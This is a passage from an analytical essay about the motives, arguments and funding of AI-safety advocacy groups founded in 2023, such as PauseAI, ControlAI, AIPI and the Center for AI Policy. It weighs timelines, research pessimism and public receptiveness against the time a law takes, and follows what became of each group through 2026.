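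Receptiveness is harder to judge in AIPI's case. The definition used here requires the willingness to be new, and one poll can't show a change. AIPI also argued that regulation was right "on the merits", a reason that would hold even if voters disliked regulation. But the institute planned to move politicians by showing them what their voters wanted, which wouldn't have worked if most voters had wanted faster AI. It could still have tried to change voters' minds, since it hoped to shape opinion as well as measure it. On balance, receptiveness is a main reason for AIPI's kind of work, though not for regulating AI.

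Miotti and Wasil's case is the hardest to judge on whether it depends on short timelines. Besides the range of two to five years, they cited DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who put an even chance on AGI by 2028, and a 1998 projection by the roboticist Hans Moravec that put AGI in the 2020s. Yet they opened their recommendations by quoting Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Privitera, who wrote that "regardless of the exact timelines" unelected technology leaders should not decide whether and how to build such systems. A reader who expected AGI in 2060 could accept that, along with proofs of safety and an international research body. But that reader would have little reason to want a worldwide cap at once, because the cap's urgency comes from the short forecast.

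The Center for AI Policy's launch post is so short that readers have to infer its pessimism. Larsen's team expected that governments would have to block unsafe development for several years, but didn't explain why it would take that long. The obvious explanation is that research is slow, but another is that companies are reckless.

One reader coded these eight texts, with no second reader to check the coding, and changing a couple of verdicts would alter the totals. If short timelines were only a supporting reason for Miotti and Wasil, they would be a main reason for Colbourn alone. If technical pessimism were a main reason for the Center, it would be a main reason in five of the eight texts instead of four. With either change, technical pessimism would still be a main reason wherever short timelines are, and this pattern is probably not an accident of the sample.

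### When a law can help

Campaigners who said research was too slow meant that it would finish after dangerous AI arrived, so their complaint depended on a belief about when that would happen. In 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez were pessimistic about current approaches to alignment, but that would have been a poor reason to leave research if they had expected AGI to be a century away.

Policy work helps only if a law takes effect before dangerous AI arrives and research has not made AI safe by then. After that, the law is too late, and if researchers solve the problem first, nobody needs it.

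The numbers below are an illustration and not anybody's forecast. Suppose that T is 3, 10 or 30 years, with equal chances.

| Research and law | T = 3 | T = 10 | T = 30 | Policy helps in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 15, L = 5 | No, law too late | Yes | No, research finishes first | 1 case of 3 |
| R = 15, L = 2 | Yes | Yes | No, research finishes first | 2 cases of 3 |
| R = 40, L = 5 | No, law too late | Yes | Yes | 2 cases of 3 |
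| R = 40, L = 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 cases of 3 |

Suppose research is 15 years from success (R) and a law is 5 years away (L). Of the cases where dangerous AI arrives in 3, 10 or 30 years, policy then helps only in the 10-year case. A receptive public and Congress might cut L to 2, and policy would then also help in the 3-year case. If L stays at 5 but greater pessimism about research raises R to 40, policy also helps in the 30-year case. Receptiveness and pessimism therefore both strengthen the argument for policy, but for different arrival dates.

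Short timelines, by contrast, do not justify policy work on their own, because they make it more likely that both research and the law will be late. If the danger is certain to arrive at T = 3 and a law takes until L = 5, policy never helps, however badly research is going. Short timelines are a better reason to give up on slow research than to take up slow legislation, and a campaigner who relies on them also has to believe that a law can pass quickly.

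Somebody who thinks a law would take too long could try to influence the companies directly, as Larsen and colleagues planned to in 2022, which requires no vote in Congress. But slowing the more careful companies might let a careless one get to AGI first, which Larsen considered the strongest argument against buying time. Larsen and colleagues guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and similar companies were more than six months ahead of less careful rivals. A law that binds everybody avoids this problem but has a larger L.

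### Putting the founders' numbers in

Miotti and Wasil came closest to giving actual values for T and L. They cited expectations of extreme danger in two to five years, so T was between 2 and 5. They hoped that a second summit would meet six months after Bletchley to consider a treaty, and that most of the major AI powers would sign it within twelve months, so L was about 1. A treaty would then arrive in time for any T in that range, but if L were 5, it would not arrive in time for any of them. Their case depended on the speed of diplomacy at least as much as on the forecast, but they argued only for the forecast.

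The major AI powers had not signed such a treaty by November 2024 and still haven't three years after Bletchley, so L is more than 3. Three of the five years have also passed without the extreme dangers they feared. A treaty could still come before the late end of their range, October 2028, but not before the early end.

Barten and Meindertsma were just as hopeful about speed. They thought the United States and Britain could each impose a pause "on very short notice", and that the autumn summit, only a few months after they wrote, would be a fitting moment to sign a treaty. Colbourn, who thought AGI might be months away, needed a law even sooner. He cited the Covid lockdowns as evidence that this was possible, though he noted that governments would this time have to act before anyone had died. He used receptiveness as a supporting reason, but with so short a timeline his case depended on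 it, because only a very sudden change in public mood could get a worldwide ban in place within months.

The same arithmetic gives the length of the halt needed. If dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in 10 years and research needs 15, governments have to delay that AI for 5 years. If research needs 40, the delay has to last 30. The longer research is expected to take, the more necessary a law becomes, but it also becomes much harder to keep in force. The Center's "multiple years" suits a modest gap between T and R, while Samoylov's wish to shut down progress on new capabilities "indefinitely" suits a very large one.

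In reality the three numbers affect one another. A law could shorten R instead of delaying T, for example by paying for alignment research, which Samoylov also wanted. If T is 10, R is 15 and L is 5, and the law tripled the pace of research from year 5, researchers would finish the remaining ten years' work in three years and four months, before the danger arrived.

Research may also speed up as AGI approaches. Larsen and colleagues thought a year of alignment work with powerful AI assistants might be worth five to ten times as much as a year in 2022. This suggests halting as late as possible, just before superintelligence. Elmore objected that nobody knows where that point is, and that a halt there would be precarious because the next step could be superintelligence. She also argued that campaigners can't choose the date, since winning support takes an unknown amount of time. This uncertainty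 about L is a reason to start early that doesn't depend on any forecast of T.

A limit on computing power would not stop AI progress entirely, because programmers would keep finding more efficient methods during a pause. The first large training run afterwards could then produce a sudden jump in capabilities. Elmore called this the one major potential harm of a pause and admitted that it could conceivably make a pause too dangerous. She suggested allowing computing power to grow on a fixed schedule, which the researcher Jaime Sevilla calls a "moving bright line". Miotti and Wasil would have let their international consortium adjust the cap as methods improved.

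### Reasons outside the three

AIPI, the Center and Elmore all argued that nobody was doing the work they proposed. That claim explains why a new group should exist, which the three reasons don't do on their own. The public might be listening, AGI might be near and research might be failing, but another group would add little if many competent ones were already lobbying Congress.

Each of them described a different gap. AIPI thought the field consisted mostly of academics and people with a vested interest in advancing AI, and lacked anyone to measure and shape public opinion. The Center for AI Policy saw a lack of immediate lobbying for a bill, and Elmore saw a lack of public campaigning. AIPI's claim was a little too strong, because Samoylov's Campaign had been testing messages on the public since the spring, though it was too small to fill much of the gap. Each group that launched in 2023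 also weakened the next one's claim that the field was empty.

A related argument was about who was suited to alignment research. Larsen and colleagues believed that the best alignment researchers might be 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, so most people would do more good by buying time for the best than by competing with them. Elmore pointed out that advocacy uses different skills and could recruit people who would never have gone into research, including herself. Both arguments could hold even if alignment research were going well, because it might still not need most of the people who want to help.

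Elmore also felt a duty to warn. She wrote that it felt wrong not to tell the public when the field wasn't on track to solve the problem itself, and that raising awareness seemed "a good in itself". PauseAI cited a remark by Jaan Tallinn, Anthropic's lead investor, that people ought to know "lives are being risked". A duty like this doesn't depend on L. A doctor owes a patient the diagnosis even when there is no treatment, and a campaigner who feels a similar duty will carry on after the policy window closes.

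The argument from democratic consent is that a few companies have no right to take this risk for everybody, or to decide what goals a powerful AI should have. Barten and Meindertsma developed the point about goals furthest. They wrote that Sam Altman and a textile worker in Bangladesh might want completely different things from a superintelligence, and that democracy is the best method anyone has found for combining such wishes, but they doubted that national democracies could control such a system. Solving alignment would not settle this argument and could even make it more pressing, because a company whose AI reliably followed instructions would have more power over everybody else.

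Miotti and Wasil's consortium addresses this concern less clearly than they suggested. They said it would bring AI under "democratic oversight", but they wanted China to be a member, and world leaders and experts would decide when to build stronger systems. Many people whose governments consented would still have had no more say than they have over OpenAI.

Distrust of companies appears in nearly all eight texts and is the most widely shared reason outside the three. Every demand for a law depends on some version of it, because a private warning would be enough if companies were sure to stop when they should. Elmore didn't want to entrust the future to "Sam Altman's beneficence", which is partly a judgement about a person. PauseAI blamed competition, which can push even well-meaning executives into taking risks. Barten and Meindertsma gave the example of OpenAI, which tested GPT-4 for seven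 months before release and published a detailed safety report. Google then released its rival PaLM 2 without mentioning similar tests. If competition is the problem, a rule that applied to every company might help, but replacing the executives would not.

### "The public is ready" and "the public must be told"

Campaigners who talked about the public in 2023 made two claims that are easy to confuse: that voters already wanted action, and that voters didn't yet know enough to want it. A poll showing widespread concern supports the first claim and weakens the second. Samoylov made only the second, though he hoped people would come to want action.

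If the public is ready, L is only the time a campaign needs to turn existing opinion into law. If the public must first be told, L also includes the time needed to persuade people, which is a problem for anyone with very short timelines. Samoylov avoided this problem by giving no date. Barten and Meindertsma admitted that society had "barely begun to let the truth sink in", but expected support to grow quickly once AI became more capable.

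Some campaigners made both claims, and both can be true. AIPI thought voters were worried but often unaware of what government could do. Colbourn quoted someone who had long avoided the subject with non-technical friends because even computer enthusiasts were hard to convince. When this person tried, the friends agreed at once. On that view, the public was ready to agree but had not heard the argument. One person's experience is weak evidence, though, and agreeing in conversation is easier than changing a vote.

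PauseAI has since favored persuasion. In a later appeal, it argued that lawmakers "face no political constituency that cares about existential risk". A member of the European Parliament had told the group that she agreed with it but could not act without public support. PauseAI now offers to build that constituency. In May 2023, it had cited a survey in which more than 60% of Americans already backed a pause. Both statements may be accurate, since people can agree with a pause without being part of a constituency for it. But PauseAI used the survey to argue that governments could act at once, and it now explains why they didn't.

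### What worried the people who signed the pause letter

The founders were a small and unusual group. The best comparison from the same months is with the experts who signed the Future of Life Institute's letter. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. The two were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), writing for a course. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. Thirty-seven people responded (about 26%), of whom 21 gave interviews and the rest filled in one of two forms. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

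These signatories signed the letter mainly to make developers, regulators and the public pay attention. Almost none had much hope of getting a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious.

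Every signatory interviewed thought AI was developing too fast, and nearly all their fears stemmed from nobody understanding how the largest models worked. Most mentioned lost jobs. Others feared convincing falsehoods, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, and fraud, such as a fake kidnapping call in a cloned voice. Several worried about power and wealth concentrating in a few companies, or about badly paid workers in poor countries who label data and moderate content. Very few mentioned the environment. James Koppel, a software researcher, was among the few who worried most about extinction, and he argued that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build the technology. Meindertsma later settled on the same percentage.

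Of the three reasons, technical pessimism comes closest to the signatories' concern that nobody could explain or control the models, though they were complaining about products already on sale more than predicting that research would fail. There is little evidence that they expected short timelines, because the only question about AGI on both forms was whether it was likely "within a lifetime", and the answers don't distinguish people who expected it in five years from people who expected it in fifty. The signatories wanted the public's attention because they thought the public misunderstood AI, which puts them closer to Samoylov than to AIPI on that question.

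The signatories agreed most with PauseAI's argument about competition. None of them thought AI could be left entirely to the free market. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, said the companies weren't trying to destroy the world, but a pause was unlikely, partly because none of them trusted the others to stop. PauseAI made the same argument in Brussels a few weeks later. The signatories did not agree on a remedy. Vardi and two others mentioned controls like those on nuclear or biological weapons. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, didn't want OpenAI to stop its work and asked for the power to inspect its training data.

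Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged that their sample was very small and biased, since it left out everyone who had refused to sign. It also leaned towards MIT and towards prominent people whom the institute had approached personally. All the interviewees approved how the paper presented them, which guards against misquotation but may have softened some views. Even so, the interviews only partly support how campaigners used the letter. PauseAI told journalists that "massive and unexpected leaps in capabilities" had prompted experts to sign, which fits the interviews fairly well. But it also cited the 27,000 signatures in a press release that began by discussing the end of humanity, while most of the signatories interviewed had other concerns.

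## Whether the stated reasons were the working reasons

When PauseAI quoted the pause letter's signatures to journalists, it chose a fact that would impress them, regardless of what the signatories feared. Founders make similar choices when they present their own reasons, so the reasons in a founding statement may differ from their *working reasons*, the ones that shaped what the group did.

In *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive*, the sociologist C. Wright Mills (1940) treated a motive as an answer to somebody who asks why you did something, or why they should help you, rather than as a force inside a person which words then describe. A good answer is one the questioner accepts, and different circles accept different answers. In an invented example, a developer who wants to build flats can mention the profit to a bank, but had better talk about housing when the neighbours ask.

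A stated motive that suits its audience can still be true, and it can affect what people do. Mills pointed out that people consider beforehand how they could defend a plan. He also distrusted critics who claim to uncover somebody's "real" motive, because they may only be describing the act in their own circle's vocabulary. Cynics are as easily satisfied that a group acted for money as donors are that it acted to save humanity.

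A group's stated reason is weak evidence of its motives when the audience likes hearing it. If the group keeps giving the same reason to people who dislike it, or gives up time and money for it, the reason probably does motivate the group.

### Different reasons for different audiences

Soon after the Bletchley summit, ControlAI turned to the EU AI Act, which was in its last weeks of negotiation. It opposed a late attempt to exempt foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* argues that the exemption would leave the most powerful AI unregulated and make small businesses liable for harms caused by models they hadn't built.

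Neither objection is about extinction, and the one about small businesses would appeal to a politician who had never thought about superintelligence. But someone who feared extinction would also have wanted the Act to cover the largest models, so the public reasons and the private fear led to the same demand. ControlAI says it defeated the exemption. The final Act did put special rules on models above a certain level of computing power, but nothing in ControlAI's account shows that its campaign was the reason.

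The next campaign is harder to explain. From December 2023 to June 2024, ControlAI worked for a ban on deepfakes, which it defined as AI-generated voices, images or videos that imitate people without their consent and that a reasonable person would mistake for real. According to ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes*, 64 British legislators backed the policy, and most of the organisations in its coalition came from outside the field of AI risk. ControlAI listed the harms of deepfakes as sexual imagery, fraud and misinformation. Even a perfect ban on deepfakes would leave a company free to build superintelligence. ControlAI wanted the ban to cover the whole supply chain, so the most likely connection is that a law holding AI developers responsible for deepfakes could become a precedent for holding them responsible for worse things. ControlAI doesn't make that argument in its account.

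Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's present strategy, wrote more bluntly in February 2026 that the group had begun with short campaigns "to get things going funding-wise", listing Bletchley, the EU AI Act and deepfakes. The group had talked about extinction in that period, "but also many other things". Later it raised enough money for a sustained campaign on extinction and superintelligence.

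One commenter called ControlAI's deepfake campaign misleading. The commenter thought it greatly exaggerated the problem with cherry-picked statistics, and guessed that ControlAI's real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour replied that the campaign's arguments were near the top of its page and the full case was in a policy report. He asked which parts of the text had exaggerated, and said that nobody had ever sent him the case against it. Neither of them went through the statistics, so the exchange doesn't settle whether the campaign was accurate.

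Alfour's admission is better evidence about motives than the commenter's guess, because it reflects badly on ControlAI. But the admission also covers the Bletchley campaign, in which ControlAI argued openly about extinction. The need for money better explains why the campaigns were short than why one of them was about deepfakes.

The episode is awkward for Alfour in particular. Two months before the deepfake campaign began, he and Connor Leahy had accused others in AI safety of hiding their wish to stop AGI behind milder proposals. ControlAI can answer that it had published its fear of extinction in October. Even so, a legislator could support the deepfake ban without learning why a group worried about superintelligence wanted it. Perlman, in *The Incoherence of the Intellectual*, complained that Mills himself had let the idea of choosing motives for other people turn into manipulation, and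 campaigners might easily do the same.

PauseAI had a similar argument internally. An organiser who spent about a year there at first thought the group should recruit people on any complaint about AI and expect them to come round to extinction later, just as people who become vegan for the environment often come round to the moral case. But when the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI art shared PauseAI's material, nobody joined, and campaigns about copyright got little attention. The organiser now thinks that extinction should be "front-and-centre" in everything PauseAI does, and that even success with the other complaints would have taken the group in the wrong direction. For this organiser, at least, extinction was the working reason, and artists' rights had been a way to recruit people.

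The evidence on PauseAI as a whole is mixed. In 2026 it ran a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job". Da Rui and Fournes describe the campaign as an accessible way into the conversation about catastrophe in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Someone who attended the group's London march that February complained that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned extinction. A director of the Australian branch estimated that about half of the people who join care much more about other problems with AI, though he said the branch always brings politicians back to extinction.

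In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, extinction made them least willing to act, with a score of 14 out of 100. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to groups that survey the public for whatever message will turn it against AI. That complaint fits the deepfake and jobs campaigns better than the founding statements. If the founders had wanted the most effective message for the public, extinction was a bad choice. They didn't have this trial in 2023, but Elmore's colleagues had already warned her against that message.

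Extinction did please one audience, though. The donors most likely to pay for this work had been worrying about it for years.

### Who paid

In October 2023, Matsakis reported that most of the new AI think tanks in Washington had links to effective altruism, and that Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. Daniel Colson said that AIPI's first funding came from anonymous donors in technology and finance. By then Colson was keeping his distance from effective altruism, whose best-known backer, Sam Bankman-Fried, had faced fraud charges since 2022. But a 2016 speaker biography listed Colson as co-director of a project to start effective altruism groups at every college.

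A week earlier Politico had published the most detailed investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the nonprofit Horizon Institute. Lazzaro (2023) called this influence covert in Fortune, which seems too strong, since Horizon listed fellows on its website. Politico also traced the funders' ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president.

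Critics inferred that the money served the companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic because only a few companies could cope with it. She also feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, a later article, applied the charge directly to the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, each of which spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023. Critics saw the lobbying as a "smokescreen" to head off regulation and competition.

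The funders denied having other motives. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said rules for the most powerful models would cost the richest companies most and so help smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. Horizon's director said the organization didn't choose fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct them to particular offices.

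Who gains from a licence depends on who needs one. The Center for AI Policy's first thresholds would have covered nearly every recent language model, including small companies' models, which gives Raji's objection some force. ControlAI's cap fits her theory poorly, because it would have stopped OpenAI and Anthropic from training anything much bigger than ChatGPT, and a company that wanted to use safety groups against its competitors would be unlikely to ask them to campaign for that. Anthropic's Jack Clark also said in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

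Other large companies fought the groups. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a campaign led by IBM and Meta, with help from Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, against new rules for advanced AI. This opposition disproves the broad claim that the groups spoke for big technology companies, but not the narrower claim about OpenAI and Anthropic.

The accusation has since changed. OpenAI was one of the supposed beneficiaries in 2023. In 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a billion-dollar plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Fortune, 2025). By April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump were accusing safety advocates of promoting rules that favour Anthropic.

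The groups founded in 2023 had very different amounts of money, and several had almost none.

| Group | Money | According to |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign for AI Safety | 37.33 Australian dollars in the bank in June 2023 | Campaign for AI Safety |
| PauseAI | Under $600,000 in total from 2023 to mid-2026 | da Rui and Fournes |
| AIPI | Anonymous donors from technology and finance | Matsakis |
| Center for AI Safety, parent of the Action Fund | $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022 | *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* |
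| Center for AI Policy | Lightspeed Grants and private donors at its launch | *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Eric Gastfriend's own money in 2023 | Matsakis |
| ControlAI | By 2026, a budget about ten times PauseAI's | Fournes, in a forum comment |

Open Philanthropy's $330 million is 550 times what PauseAI raised in three years. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy guessed that only about $20 million of the $800 million spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5%, goes to direct advocacy, though the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. The critics were right that a few rich donors dominated the field, but those donors mostly paid for research and fellowships.

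Jaan Tallinn, the backer of Lightspeed Grants, was an early investor in Anthropic, but he was helping to fund the Center, which wanted the government to be able to shut down Anthropic's projects. A commenter on the Center's later appeal for funds praised him for this, and suspected that most other big funders avoided groups that might slow AI because they or their friends had invested in it. The commenter wasn't sure this explained the Center's troubles.

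Funders can shape a movement by choosing people who already agree with them, without changing anybody's mind. If donors in 2023 preferred groups that talked about extinction, those groups would have survived more often than groups that talked about jobs, even if every founder was sincere. This is the most plausible way for money to have influenced the stated reasons, and it would leave little trace in the documents. Outsiders cannot check this for AIPI, because its donors were anonymous.

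### The Center for AI Policy runs out of money

In May 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who had succeeded Thomas Larsen as the Center's director, appealed to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for donations. He wrote that the Center had about $150,000 left and needed $133,000 a month. A year earlier, donors had written six-figure cheques after half an hour on Zoom. Now Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and several others had turned it down. MIRI, which had itself moved from research to policy, had also declined. The Center soon closed. Kraus wrote in the Center's newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, that it was closing after two years of work because of "a lack of funding".

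Green-Lowe blamed the funders. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he counted three researchers on AI governance for every advocate and argued that most grant-makers were academics who undervalued politics. He also said in forum comments that Larsen had lost interest, mostly for private reasons, and that funders had read far too much into this. He wrote that he would have accepted their judgement if anybody had told him whom the Center had offended or which of its proposals were unrealistic, but nobody did.

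The former employee was more critical of the Center, saying that it hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked a clear direction, and that two founding members left early. The former employee at first thought that funders opposed advocacy in general, but dropped that view after talking to people who knew these funders. They seemed willing to fund advocacy but set a very high standard for it, partly because bad lobbying can make an issue partisan. Someone who worked in government relations suggested another possible cause, that the press coverage of 2023 had made donors nervous about supporting federal policy work.

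The Center's conduct is better evidence of why Larsen founded it than his departure is, particularly if he left for private reasons. It had promised legislation and lobbying straight away, and it published a complete model bill in April 2024. By its own count, it held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three of those offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, none of which passed. Staff also ran briefings on AI and music or AI and education to meet congressional aides who wouldn't have come to hear about extinction, a mild form of the choice of motive that Mills described.

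The Center's view of the opportunity changed. In August 2023, Larsen had wanted to use "this policy window". In 2025, Green-Lowe thought the window had arguably opened in spring 2023, when Congress panicked over warnings from Yoshua Bengio and Sam Altman, and that the movement had wasted it because it had no bill and no lobbyists ready. By then the Center no longer aimed to pass its bill in any particular year. A disaster could make lawmakers want a plan, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 had led to the Patriot Act, and the Center wanted them to know and trust its plan before that happened. This fits the Center's original stated reason fairly well, because its strategy had always depended on Congress's attention, and when that attention faded, the Center prepared for it to return.

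### ControlAI goes to the lawmakers

ControlAI returned to the subject of extinction in March 2025 with its Direct Institutional Plan. Staff email politicians, brief them in person about superintelligence and ask them to publicly support binding regulation. Alfour argued that persuasion is the easiest part because people naturally care about staying alive. He said most lawmakers had simply never heard about the danger. By early 2026 ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had given their support. The House of Lords also held two debates that January, one on extinction risk from AI and one on a possible moratorium on superintelligence.

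Alfour took this as proof that the experts who had told ControlAI to avoid the subject were wrong. One commenter objected that only 35 of the supporters sat in the House of Commons, about 5% of its 650 members, and that the others were in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The commenter looked up five of the MPs at random and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence. The search turned up either nothing for the other four or remarks about deepfakes and data centres. Another commenter distinguished easy political acts, such as signing a statement, from passing a law that would cost companies a lot of money. Alfour answered that he hadn't written a report on ControlAI's impact, and that his point was that politicians could hear about extinction and had done so.

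ControlAI's own figures support him on that narrower point. The deepfake campaign won 64 legislators in about seven months and the extinction campaign won 112 in a little over a year, so both won roughly nine a month. This suggests that lawmakers were nearly as willing to sign a statement about extinction as one about deepfakes, though it doesn't show that they would vote for a moratorium. The comparison is rough because ControlAI probably had more staff and money for the second campaign.

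The plan fits what ControlAI said in October 2023 much better than the deepfake campaign did. If ControlAI believed its forecast of extreme dangers within two to five years, it spent at least an eighth, and possibly more than a quarter, of the time it thought was left on deepfakes, which had little to do with superintelligence. Alfour's explanation makes this easier to understand, since a group without money can't run a long campaign. But it also means that in its first months ControlAI chose its work at least as much to survive as to act on its forecast.

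### PauseAI prepares for a window

By mid-2026 PauseAI had a new chief executive, Maxime Fournes, and was trying to organise the worried voters it thought politicians were waiting for. Da Rui and Fournes think that a sudden event will eventually make a treaty possible for a short time, and that a movement can't form fast enough after the event, so volunteers and local groups have to be in place beforehand.

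A commenter who otherwise supported PauseAI pointed out, as a counterexample, that the American government had just banned Anthropic's Fable model without any public movement asking it to. Fournes replied that a decision made by a few people at the top can easily be undone the same way. The government lifted the ban within three weeks.

PauseAI's conduct fits the argument about competition in its Brussels press release. Its *Theory of Change* still lists the race first among the reasons there is no pause. Da Rui and Fournes say openly that the pause is a means of preventing catastrophe and that they would back a better one. They keep the pause as the slogan because, they say, a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand". Mills would have recognised this as a motive chosen to bring people together.

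Long-term organising fits less well with Meindertsma's talk of "the next couple of months". People who really expected superintelligence that soon would have little use for a federation charter, or for organisers who train other organisers over several years. People who thought disaster was possible soon and likely later might still want both, and this view is closer to what Meindertsma argued in his longer interviews.

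PauseAI was due to run out of money in October 2026. It asked for $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned, or $3.5 million to expand everywhere at once. It is unclear whether donors provided any of this. The group had never paid its founders much. Fournes left a ten-year career in deep learning and worked for PauseAI full-time without pay for two years, and a software developer who joined in early 2026 quit a job to volunteer. People rarely give up a salary for a reason they invented for the press, so these choices suggest that both believed what they said about the danger, though not that they were right.
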